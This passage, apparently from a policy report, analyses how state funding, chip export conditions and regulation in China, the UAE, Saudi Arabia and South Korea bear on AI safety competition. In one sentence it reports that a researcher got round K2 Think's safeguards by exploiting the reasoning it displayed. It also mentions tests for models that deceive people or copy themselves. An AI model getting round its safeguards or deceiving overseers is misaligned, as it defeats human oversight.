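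State investors can offer things that a venture capital firm cannot. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Cheng that they bring computing power, data and industrial connections as well as money. China Mobile has a large cloud business and hundreds of millions of customers, and Wang expects it could build Kimi into its telecoms services. China Mobile would then have a commercial reason to want new versions of Kimi quickly, whatever the ministry in charge of security thought.

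The government has also made it harder for AI companies to accept American money. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, blocked the American company Meta from acquiring Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review of foreign investment to undo a cross-border AI deal.

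The same month, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American capital without explicit approval. The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* also names the developer StepFun, and says that officials told ByteDance, TikTok's owner, not to let existing shareholders sell shares to Americans without clearance. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify them.

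If they are accurate, the policy leaves Chinese developers more dependent on domestic investors, and especially on the state if private investors lose enthusiasm for AI. It also removes one way foreign shareholders might have pressed a Chinese company to adopt safety practices common abroad, although there is little sign that American investors were doing this.

### Guidance funds, computing power and laboratories

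The DeepSeek investment is a small part of China's public spending on AI. Much of the rest goes through guidance funds, in which a central or local government puts in some of the capital and invites state companies, banks and private investors to add more. A management company then chooses what to buy. Luong, Arnold and Murphy counted 1,741 such funds by early 2020 in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), a study for CSET. The funds covered many industries and had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of a combined target of 11 trillion.

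Local governments often used their investment funds to lure companies from other cities, which led to duplicate projects across the country. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told them to stop creating funds for this purpose. It also told officials to tolerate some failed investments, since fund managers who fear blame for every loss tend to avoid young companies.

At the end of 2025 the central government launched a national venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan of its own money. The fund has a planned life of 20 years and is meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan in total for AI and other advanced technologies. In Gan's model, competing labs refuse to wait for more safety testing mainly because they fear that a rival will win. Long-term investors can wait for that testing, but their patience does not remove the labs' fear.

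Public money also pays for computing power. Since 2022 the national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan has directed data centres towards inland regions with cheap electricity and land, while the city subsidies described earlier reduce developers' computing costs. The government also supports state laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which both build their own models, publish research and train people who later join private companies.

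The Communist Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), published in October 2025, called for China to apply AI throughout industry, science, public services and government, and to improve AI laws and ethical guidelines. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 had already set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets reward widespread use more than having the most advanced AI. They give officials reason to care about faults that would put users off, but also to dislike rules that slow adoption.

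### Whether state investors choose well

State funds would have little effect on the global AI race if they mostly backed weak companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues examined whether they did in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), using records of investments by government and private venture funds in China. Government funds invested in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

The economists compared the companies before and after they received money. The companies that government funds chose had weaker earlier records, such as how much software they had produced, than those that private funds chose, but they then grew faster. Government funds also spread their money more widely across the country. Private funds tended to invest in a company after government funds did, especially when a local government had backed a company with a weak record.

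One explanation is that local officials know things about nearby companies that distant investors do not. But the comparison cannot establish that officials choose well, because a company that starts small can grow quickly in percentage terms, and a government that owns shares in a company may also help it grow by giving it contracts, data or cheap premises. This hardly matters for the effect on competition, since there are more viable developers either way.

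DeepSeek and Moonshot are exceptions to the pattern. Both had well-known models before the large state investments of 2026, and private investors put in most of the money.

A field experiment suggests why successful companies may keep the state at a distance. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu surveyed investors and fund managers in Chinese private equity who together handled nearly $1 trillion. Participants rated profiles of possible partners with randomly varied characteristics. The researchers used these ratings to match participants with real partners, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. On average, private fund management firms disliked investors with government ties. The best-performing firms disliked them most, while government-owned firms did not mind. Further evidence pointed to political interference in decisions as the main reason for this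 dislike.

The participants were fund managers, not AI developers, but DeepSeek's terms look like a response to the same worry. A strong company can accept state money without giving the state voting rights, while a weaker one may have to accept whatever conditions come with the money. Any safety conditions the state imposed would therefore probably bind the developers that matter least to the race.

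### Rules on what a chatbot may say

China controls AI services more directly through regulation than through ownership. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Registration works much like a licence, because the CAC can refuse it.

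A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment must cover, in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions about these risks. At least 90 percent of the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions must be acceptable.

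In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The second requirement stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything political. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

Most of China's pre-release rules concern content. Carnegie Endowment (2023), a report from a Washington think tank, identifies information control as a central goal of the country's early AI regulations. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to the Communist Party's long-standing concerns about what circulates online. The content rules still have some value for broader safety, because a company that must test its model against thousands of questions before release needs testers, records and a way to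 fix failures. The government could later add questions about weapons or cyberattacks to the same procedure.

This kind of approval can delay a product by months. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, soon after the Interim Measures took effect. Nearly six months was a long delay when the whole industry was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. However, Baidu's domestic rivals also had to wait, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the rule was much easier for Baidu to bear than one that applied to it alone would have been.

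Baidu kept developing the technology while it waited. Invited users and business customers could try ERNIE Bot, and Baidu announced an improved version of the underlying model in June. The rule delayed public release but not training. Such a delay helps if the danger comes from people using a model, but it does little about a danger that arises inside a laboratory or about a race to build the most capable system.

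The Interim Measures also became weaker before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, to retrain a model within three months of a serious failure, and to pay fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version required "effective measures" to improve data quality, removed the deadline and the specific fines, and exempted research. Worry about falling behind the United States may have contributed, but so may China's slow economy and objections from its technology companies. The episode is poor evidence that one government's subsidies weaken another's rules, because OpenAI was privately funded.

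Since then China has mostly added rules. From September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a label that people can notice, a hidden one in the file's metadata, or both. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao) describes three more sets of measures, introduced in July 2026, on AI ethics, AI agents and systems that imitate people. State investment in developers grew rapidly in the same months, but there is no sign that it led the government to loosen its control of content.

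### Rules on dangerous capabilities

A model that gives faultless answers about Chinese politics could still help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power station. The technical document of February 2024 urges providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the risk that people will use AI to make malicious software or biological and chemical weapons. But none of its 31 test categories covers these dangers, and it sets no pass mark for them.

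The fullest official account of such risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The first version discussed weapons and the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI. Version 2.0 gives more attention to loss of control and to the spread of open models, and proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. The framework is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

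Legislation has moved more slowly. The Cybersecurity Law now includes an article on AI that requires the state to support innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies, though it provides a legal basis for later rules. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft of a general AI law.

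In April 2026, ten government agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research, which could in principle apply to a project before anyone trains a model. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that the measures build on a system that makes institutions mainly responsible for reviewing their own work. A developer that wants to move quickly would therefore review its own project.

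China therefore does not appear to have a general law requiring developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks before release, comparable to its requirement that they test for prohibited content or to the duties on large-scale risk in the European Union's AI Act.

State-funded researchers have filled part of the gap. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory then tested models from several countries for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, giving biological and chemical advice, deceiving people and copying themselves. None had crossed a red line. Private developers had little commercial reason to pay for this work, so it is a good example of public money adding to safety. But nothing obliges DeepSeek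 or Moonshot to run the tests or act on the results.

Anthropic's Mythos model added to Beijing's concern by drawing attention to how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks, and it also led Chinese companies to seek similar models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel could help contain an accident, but it does not require developers in either country to do anything before releasing a model.

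### Draft controls on AI exports

In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology.

On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. They were part of a draft revision covering 40 technologies, which would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives examples from the prohibited list, including the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of agents that serve national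 defence or core government work.

The effect on other models depends on how they reach foreigners:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A company deploys a model containing restricted technology on servers overseas | Covered |
| Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
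| A new open-source export of restricted technology | Simplified licensing |

The exemption for open-source releases thus covers only what people can already download. A new release may still need permission if it contains restricted technology. This gives officials a chance to stop a dangerous model before its weights are public, after which they cannot prevent it from spreading.

It is less clear whether they would use that chance for safety. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and mentioned AI that can write and alter malicious software by itself. It also wants to protect valuable technology, and a rule designed for that may miss the most dangerous cases. For example, a foreigner could use a restricted model for a cyberattack through an ordinary website, which the draft leaves open. An export rule also would not protect people in China from a model released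 there.

Early signs suggest that approval will be easy for favoured companies. From the day it published the draft, the ministry required exporters to register certain transfers until the final rules take effect. An account affiliated with state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), reported that by 22 October, six days later, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. That left officials very little time to examine a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, unless they had begun earlier.

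The draft is evidence against the simplest version of a race to the bottom, because a government that cared only about winning foreign users would not require its developers to get even a simplified licence to reach them. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, described the July talks on the Trivium China Podcast as an attempt to balance several priorities, including the competitiveness of Chinese models and security risks.

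### A lever for safety or a stake in speed

Owning part of DeepSeek might help Beijing make it safer. A shareholder can ask questions that a regulator might not think of, and a company that expects to need more capital has a reason to keep its investors happy. The national fund can also sell the shares it bought in June at any time, which would embarrass DeepSeek even though the stake is small.

But the government already had stronger means of control before it acquired its 0.3 percent stake in DeepSeek. The CAC could keep ERNIE Bot from the public, and the NDRC could block the sale of Manus, though neither was a shareholder. If Beijing wanted DeepSeek to test for biological risks before its next release, it could add the test to the registration process without using its stake, and the requirement would also cover every other Chinese provider.

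State investors have a new financial interest in DeepSeek, having put nearly 30 billion yuan into it over the two rounds. 郑 reports that the company is preparing to list its shares on Shanghai's technology exchange. A long delay for safety tests would now cost state-owned companies money, most of all in the months before the listing. They cannot vote for either speed or safety, but they could still complain to a ministry. Liang, who controls the votes, has repeatedly told investors that the goal remains artificial general intelligence, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

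The regulator has mixed duties too. In August 2026 the CAC, which decides whether a chatbot may open to the public, issued a plan for 2026 to 2030 to help Chinese digital and AI companies grow and compete abroad. The Trivium China Podcast notes that the plan also has pointed language about companies that behave badly overseas. Many governments have one agency both promote and police an industry, and the usual worry is that the agency will put promotion first when the two conflict.

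On present evidence, the investments have given Beijing more reason to want rapid AI development than power to make it safe. That reason is still weak compared with the Communist Party's interest in staying in control, which explains why the content rules have survived and grown. No similarly powerful interest within the system favours protection against catastrophic risks, although the fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks may be creating one. The clearest sign of this would be a change in the registration rules under which the CAC began to refuse models for their capabilities as well as their output.

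## The Gulf states: sovereign wealth and American conditions on chips

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the state or the ruling family owns or chairs most of the important AI organisations, whereas China's government regulates AI developers that it barely owns. Either Gulf government could therefore impose almost any safety rule it wanted. But neither country makes advanced chips, and the United States decides how many they can buy. American officials have used that power to make extensive demands of Gulf companies, nearly all aimed at keeping technology away from China.

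### What the UAE has built

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research centre, develops the Falcon family of open-weight models. Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models when TII released it in September 2023. TII trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia processors rented from Amazon. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its Falcon-H1 family of 2025 has 34 billion parameters.

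The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi founded in 2019, trains researchers and builds models. It worked with the Emirati company G42 and the American chip designer Cerebras on Jais, an Arabic and English model, and K2 Think, a reasoning model.

G42 is at the centre of the national programme. It is formally private, but its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Microsoft. One G42 subsidiary, Khazna, builds data centres, and another, Core42, sells cloud computing. In 2024 Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, which invests in AI around the world. Within days of its launch, MGX was discussing a stake in OpenAI's planned chip venture, according to DT Next's *Abu Dhabi-backed investment firm in talks to back OpenAI’s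 chip venture*.

The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024 (Joshi, 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). The sums for individual projects cover everything from finished work to promises. The Microsoft figures below (The National, 2026) represent private American money, but that money pays for much of the computing capacity already in the country.

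| Project or pledge | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi's government cloud | $3.54 billion | Running |
| Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and others | About $30 billion | First 200 megawatts built but not yet in service |
| Microsoft in the UAE, 2023 to 2025 | $7.3 billion | Commitment period over |
| Microsoft in the UAE, 2026 to 2029 | About $8 billion | Pledged |
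| Emirati investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion | Pledged; the UAE says it is ahead of schedule |

Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States, with G42 leading a group of American partners. At full size, the campus could hold 2.5 million AI processors, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026).

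Most of those processors would serve American companies. A preliminary agreement of May 2025 allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, and G42 would get a fifth of them, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report. American customers are expected to use and resell the computing power from G42's site, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Falcon and Jais are too far behind the frontier to put much pressure on the leading developers. The campus could affect the race more, by giving some of those developers more compute.

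### How the bargain with Washington developed

In 2023, the United States extended its restrictions on chip sales to cover the UAE because officials feared that China could obtain chips through intermediaries. The strictest controls cover processors that roughly match or exceed the power of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, and computers that contain them.

G42 was an obvious worry because Huawei, the Chinese technology company that Washington had blacklisted, had supplied it with servers and other data centre equipment. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, as Fortune (2023) reported. G42 also began selling its Chinese investments, which had included about $100 million of shares in ByteDance. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm,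 and regard the move as an attempt to hide the connection.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In return, it got a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal.

The Trump administration offered far more chips, but it was slow to let G42 own them. In May 2025, officials discussing the plan had not settled its security conditions, and some people in the Pentagon doubted that G42 would fully separate from China, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025). In October, the first licences under the new arrangement went only to American companies operating in the UAE. A G42 spokesperson responded by promoting the company's "gold-standard" protections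 against diversion, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported.

G42 got its own approval in November 2025, for the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. That is 7 percent of the 500,000 a year in the preliminary agreement, or about a third of G42's annual share. The Commerce Department made the sale conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). G42 said in a press release that it would run the chips under its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of compliance rules approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

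By February 2026 G42 had also agreed to let American officials monitor its data centres. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told Congress that the company would build a system to let those officials confirm that nobody was using its chips in breach of export rules. G42 presented this work as part of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to secure their supplies of chips and AI. The system should verify where each chip is, who physically controls it and whether its use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. G42 hopes that other Pax Silica countries will copy the system.

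Competition for chips therefore raised security standards. G42 wanted a scarce American product, and each concession made its next request easier to grant. This resembles the Brussels effect, except that foreign companies were adopting strict rules to buy from a supplier rather than to sell in a market.

### The rules since July 2026

The current arrangement rests on a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the rule approves buyers one by one and still requires a licence for everyone else. The official text, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sorts buyers as follows.

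| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Licence needed unless Washington approves the company |

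G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply for approval again. G42 executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to Americans, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. The UAE created G42's programme partly to have its own AI, but may have to give up control of the company to keep it supplied with American chips.

The official text gives several reasons for the easier treatment, including the UAE's work on export controls and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The rule thus rewards the UAE for being an ally as well as for guarding chips carefully, and the UAE might have received much of the easier treatment even with weaker monitoring.

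Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips might still rent them from a data centre abroad. American officials then began to require a licence from exporters who know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them.

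The rule applies worldwide, and G42's exemption does not appear to cover it. Under the July text, approved buyers must still obey the part of the regulations on dangerous uses and users, which now includes the November rule. Data centres that were already renting this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

### Who checks

G42's own equipment will provide much of the evidence that it is following the rules. American officials can examine the results, and the Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. Microsoft also has audit rights. One officer cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of processors, so enforcement depends heavily on whether G42 could falsify its monitoring data. G42 says it plans to build in "cryptographic accountability", which could make falsification harder if someone outside the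 company controls the keys.

Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 is helping to write standards that govern its own purchases. They also have doubts about its past. According to a 2022 American intelligence assessment reported by the *Financial Times*, G42 passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation false and defamatory. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had cut its ties with China.

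The administration may also have reasons to be lenient. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule "corrupt". Helberg rejected any connection, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has made a formal finding of wrongdoing. The arrangement shows a weakness in conditions that one government can grant or waive privately, because a buyer can try to improve its terms by pleasing the people who set them as well as by improving its security.

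### How much is running

In December 2026 Khazna finished two buildings that will provide the campus's first 200 megawatts, and began testing their equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. This is a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4 percent of the capacity planned for the whole campus. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

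It is unclear how much of the remaining capacity will be on the original site. Iran named Stargate UAE as a target during the war, and in September Reuters reported that the UAE would replace the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Spreading the capacity across more sites would make it safer from missiles but would give inspectors more buildings to watch.

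The plans also rely heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, warned that upheaval at the company in November could complicate the plans. G42 is looking at other chip designers and already works with AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras. All three are American, so buying from them would leave the UAE equally dependent on Washington.

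### What the conditions protect

The American conditions protect chips from smuggling and, increasingly, from remote use by Chinese companies. They should also make it harder to steal the weights of American models running in the Gulf, since a thief would have to get past the same guards, access controls and monitoring. The weights themselves have less legal protection than once seemed likely. The Biden administration created an export control category for the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule abolished it.

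None of the published conditions concerns how a model behaves. When a new company in the UAE applies for approval, American officials consider national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance. They do not have to ask whether the company tests if its models can help someone make biological weapons, or whether it would delay releasing a model that failed such a test. An approved company could train a dangerous model on approved chips and publish the weights without breaking the export rules. The agreement behind Microsoft's investment did refer to responsible AI development, but its full terms are not public.

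K2 Think illustrates the gap. MBZUAI and G42 built it on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the restrictions on Chinese hardware do not prevent the use of Chinese models. Within hours of its release in September 2025, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI got round its safeguards by studying the reasoning it displayed to users. K2 Think was too weak for this to cause much harm, but the same failure in a frontier model would be serious, and even perfect tracking of the chips would not prevent it.

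Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that the United States keeps control of chips and frontier models but lets the countries that buy American AI decide how to configure it and what rules govern its use. The UAE has relied mainly on voluntary principles for AI developers, including a national charter published in 2024.

The monitoring could later be useful for safety. A rule limiting how fast developers may train more capable systems, such as the one in Gan's model, would need some way to verify what large data centres are doing. G42's system is meant to do part of this by reporting where chips are and what they are for. The April 2027 deadline also gives Washington a chance to ask for safety tests in exchange for continued access. The Stanford FSI memo discussed trading access for safety commitments, which would be easier to try with the UAE than with most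 countries because the two governments already have a working agreement.

### G42's safety framework

G42 signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and published a *Frontier AI Safety Framework* in February 2025. The framework sets thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological attacks and cyberattacks. G42 promises to test its most capable models for these abilities as it develops them.

A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger protection. The framework sets four levels for deployment safeguards, such as filtering harmful requests, and four for security measures, such as protecting the weights from theft. G42 promises to restrict a model's use if it cannot provide the necessary deployment safeguards, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot provide the necessary security. An internal board oversees the framework, and G42 promises audits.

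The pause is the strongest of these promises, since it would apply before release, unlike China's registration rules. It is also the least likely to matter soon, because G42's models would have to become much more capable to reach the thresholds. Until then, the company can keep its promise without giving up much. The first version set no threshold for systems that might escape their developers' control.

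More importantly, the framework covers only G42's own models. The most capable systems on the campus will probably belong to OpenAI or another American tenant, which will follow its own safety policy. As a landlord, G42 could write minimum safety standards into its leases, but this would put it at a disadvantage against other landlords with power and chips to offer, the nearest of which is in Saudi Arabia.

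### Saudi Arabia's offer to foreign customers

Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, HUMAIN, in May 2025. HUMAIN belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and develops data centres and an Arabic language model called ALLaM. It aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its chief executive told Semafor that customers had already taken all the capacity in its existing data centres and those under construction.

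HUMAIN received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 processors, with similar conditions. The UAE's exemption of July 2026 did not extend to Saudi Arabia, whose purchases still need licences. Saudi Arabia has kept warmer relations with Chinese companies than the UAE has. If Washington eventually gives HUMAIN the same treatment in return for cutting those ties and accepting monitoring, that would be further evidence that rivalry between the two Gulf states improves chip security.

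In attracting foreign customers, Saudi Arabia proposes to compete through its laws. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which some data centres on Saudi soil could operate under the law of another country. It describes three arrangements:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use, with privileges similar to those of an embassy.
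- In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre, and the law of a foreign country would apply under an agreement between the two governments.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would keep each customer's data under the law of a designated foreign country, and Saudi authorities would help that country's courts to enforce their orders.

The draft is a clear case of a government using rules to compete for AI investment, but not simply by offering weaker ones. A European ministry that stored its data in Riyadh could keep the protection of European law, which may be stricter than Saudi law. The draft might even remove one reason to move a data centre to Saudi Arabia, because a company could not escape its home country's rules if they still applied there.

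A customer from a country with few AI rules would bring few with it, and the draft, which mainly covers jurisdiction over data, sets no safety tests. A regulator in Brussels or Seoul would also find it harder to investigate an accident thousands of kilometres away, even with Saudi help. The earlier finding was that competition affects the enforcement of labour law more than its wording, which suggests that weak enforcement is the greater danger here.

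G42 offers a commercial version of the same idea. Its "Digital Embassies", announced in January (G42, 2026), would let governments keep legal authority over their data and AI systems wherever the hardware is. Two neighbours with similar resources now advertise to the same customers that they will not impose local rules. This would be an example of regulatory chill, because it makes it harder for either country to introduce a demanding safety law for data centres.

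### Gulf money in American AI companies

Gulf funds also own shares in leading AI companies. MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024 and became one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre project. MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund have both invested in Elon Musk's xAI, and HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026.

Anthropic initially kept more distance, turning down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. In July 2025, however, *WIRED* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff in a message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion available, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit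 from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business.

Amodei still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, because they could give authoritarian governments control over powerful AI, but he distinguished this from taking Gulf money. He said that Anthropic had tried and failed to discourage the whole industry from courting the region, which left it at a disadvantage to less reluctant competitors. It would therefore look for purely financial Gulf investors. He warned that a company hoping for more money in the next funding round may find it harder to refuse an investor's other requests.

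Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic's $13 billion round two months later, and MGX was one of the lead investors in the company's $30 billion round in February 2026.

This is better evidence for a race to the bottom than anything in the Chinese case. A developer relaxed one of its own standards, and its chief executive named competitors' behaviour and the availability of state money as reasons. But the standard was about whose money to accept. Nothing public suggests that Gulf investors have asked Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI to test less or release models sooner, and a financial investor without a board seat would have trouble insisting on it. The more likely effect is indirect, because extra capital lets all three companies train larger models, and each then has to keep up with the others.

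MGX has shares in all three companies, so it gains little when one overtakes another, and it could lose its entire investment in a catastrophe. It therefore has less reason than any of their founders to want a race, and would have some reason to support a common limit on the speed of AI development. Its stakes are probably too small for it to bring one about, and there is no public sign that it has tried.

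## South Korea: a state contest for national models alongside a binding AI law

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT pays companies to build national AI models. Since January 2026 it has also administered a general AI law that binds the same companies. The ministry can therefore set its own conditions for developers, whereas Gulf developers make their promises to Washington in exchange for chips. The Korean ministry can score safety when it decides whom to fund, or it can enforce the law, but so far it has used both powers lightly.

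### Five teams and an elimination every six months

In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia to build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the consortia. The ministry offered about 200 billion won ($136 million) for processors, data and research staff, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project*. It planned to eliminate one team every six months until two remained. Each team aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

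SK Telecom and Naver Cloud also supplied processors that other teams used. Some teams reportedly couldn't run these at full speed, and the ministry moved the first evaluation from December to January.

LG AI Research won that round with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. The ministry eliminated NC AI because of its score. It also eliminated Naver Cloud, which was among the top four, for failing a separate test of independence.

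According to Digital Today, the test allowed teams to use open-source designs and tools but required them to train their models from newly initialised weights, not from weights that someone else had trained. Teams also had to disclose what they had borrowed and be able to run and improve their models in any situation, free of outside control. Naver Cloud had used open-source components for processing video and sound, and the ministry found that it had not met the requirement on new weights, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reported. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply. In September 2026 a consortium it leads won a different government project, to build a cybersecurity model.

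A model that failed the independence test could not make up for it with high marks elsewhere. The published criteria did not treat safety this way, so a model with poor safety results would lose a few points, which it could make up in mathematics.

The ministry had wanted four teams in the second round, so it opened an extra place, and the start-up Motif Technologies won it. In *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, 최 (2026) reported from parliament's annual audit that five of the eight judges who chose Motif had judged earlier stages of the contest, and that three had sat on the panel for the round that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI.

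### Scoring the second round

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and sent the other three teams through to a third round. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, describes the five parts of the score:

- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance from an independent testing firm, counted for 25 points.
- A test from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, counted for 15.
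- Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points, of which 10 were for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider impact.
- Forty-nine heads of AI start-ups tried the models and awarded up to 15.
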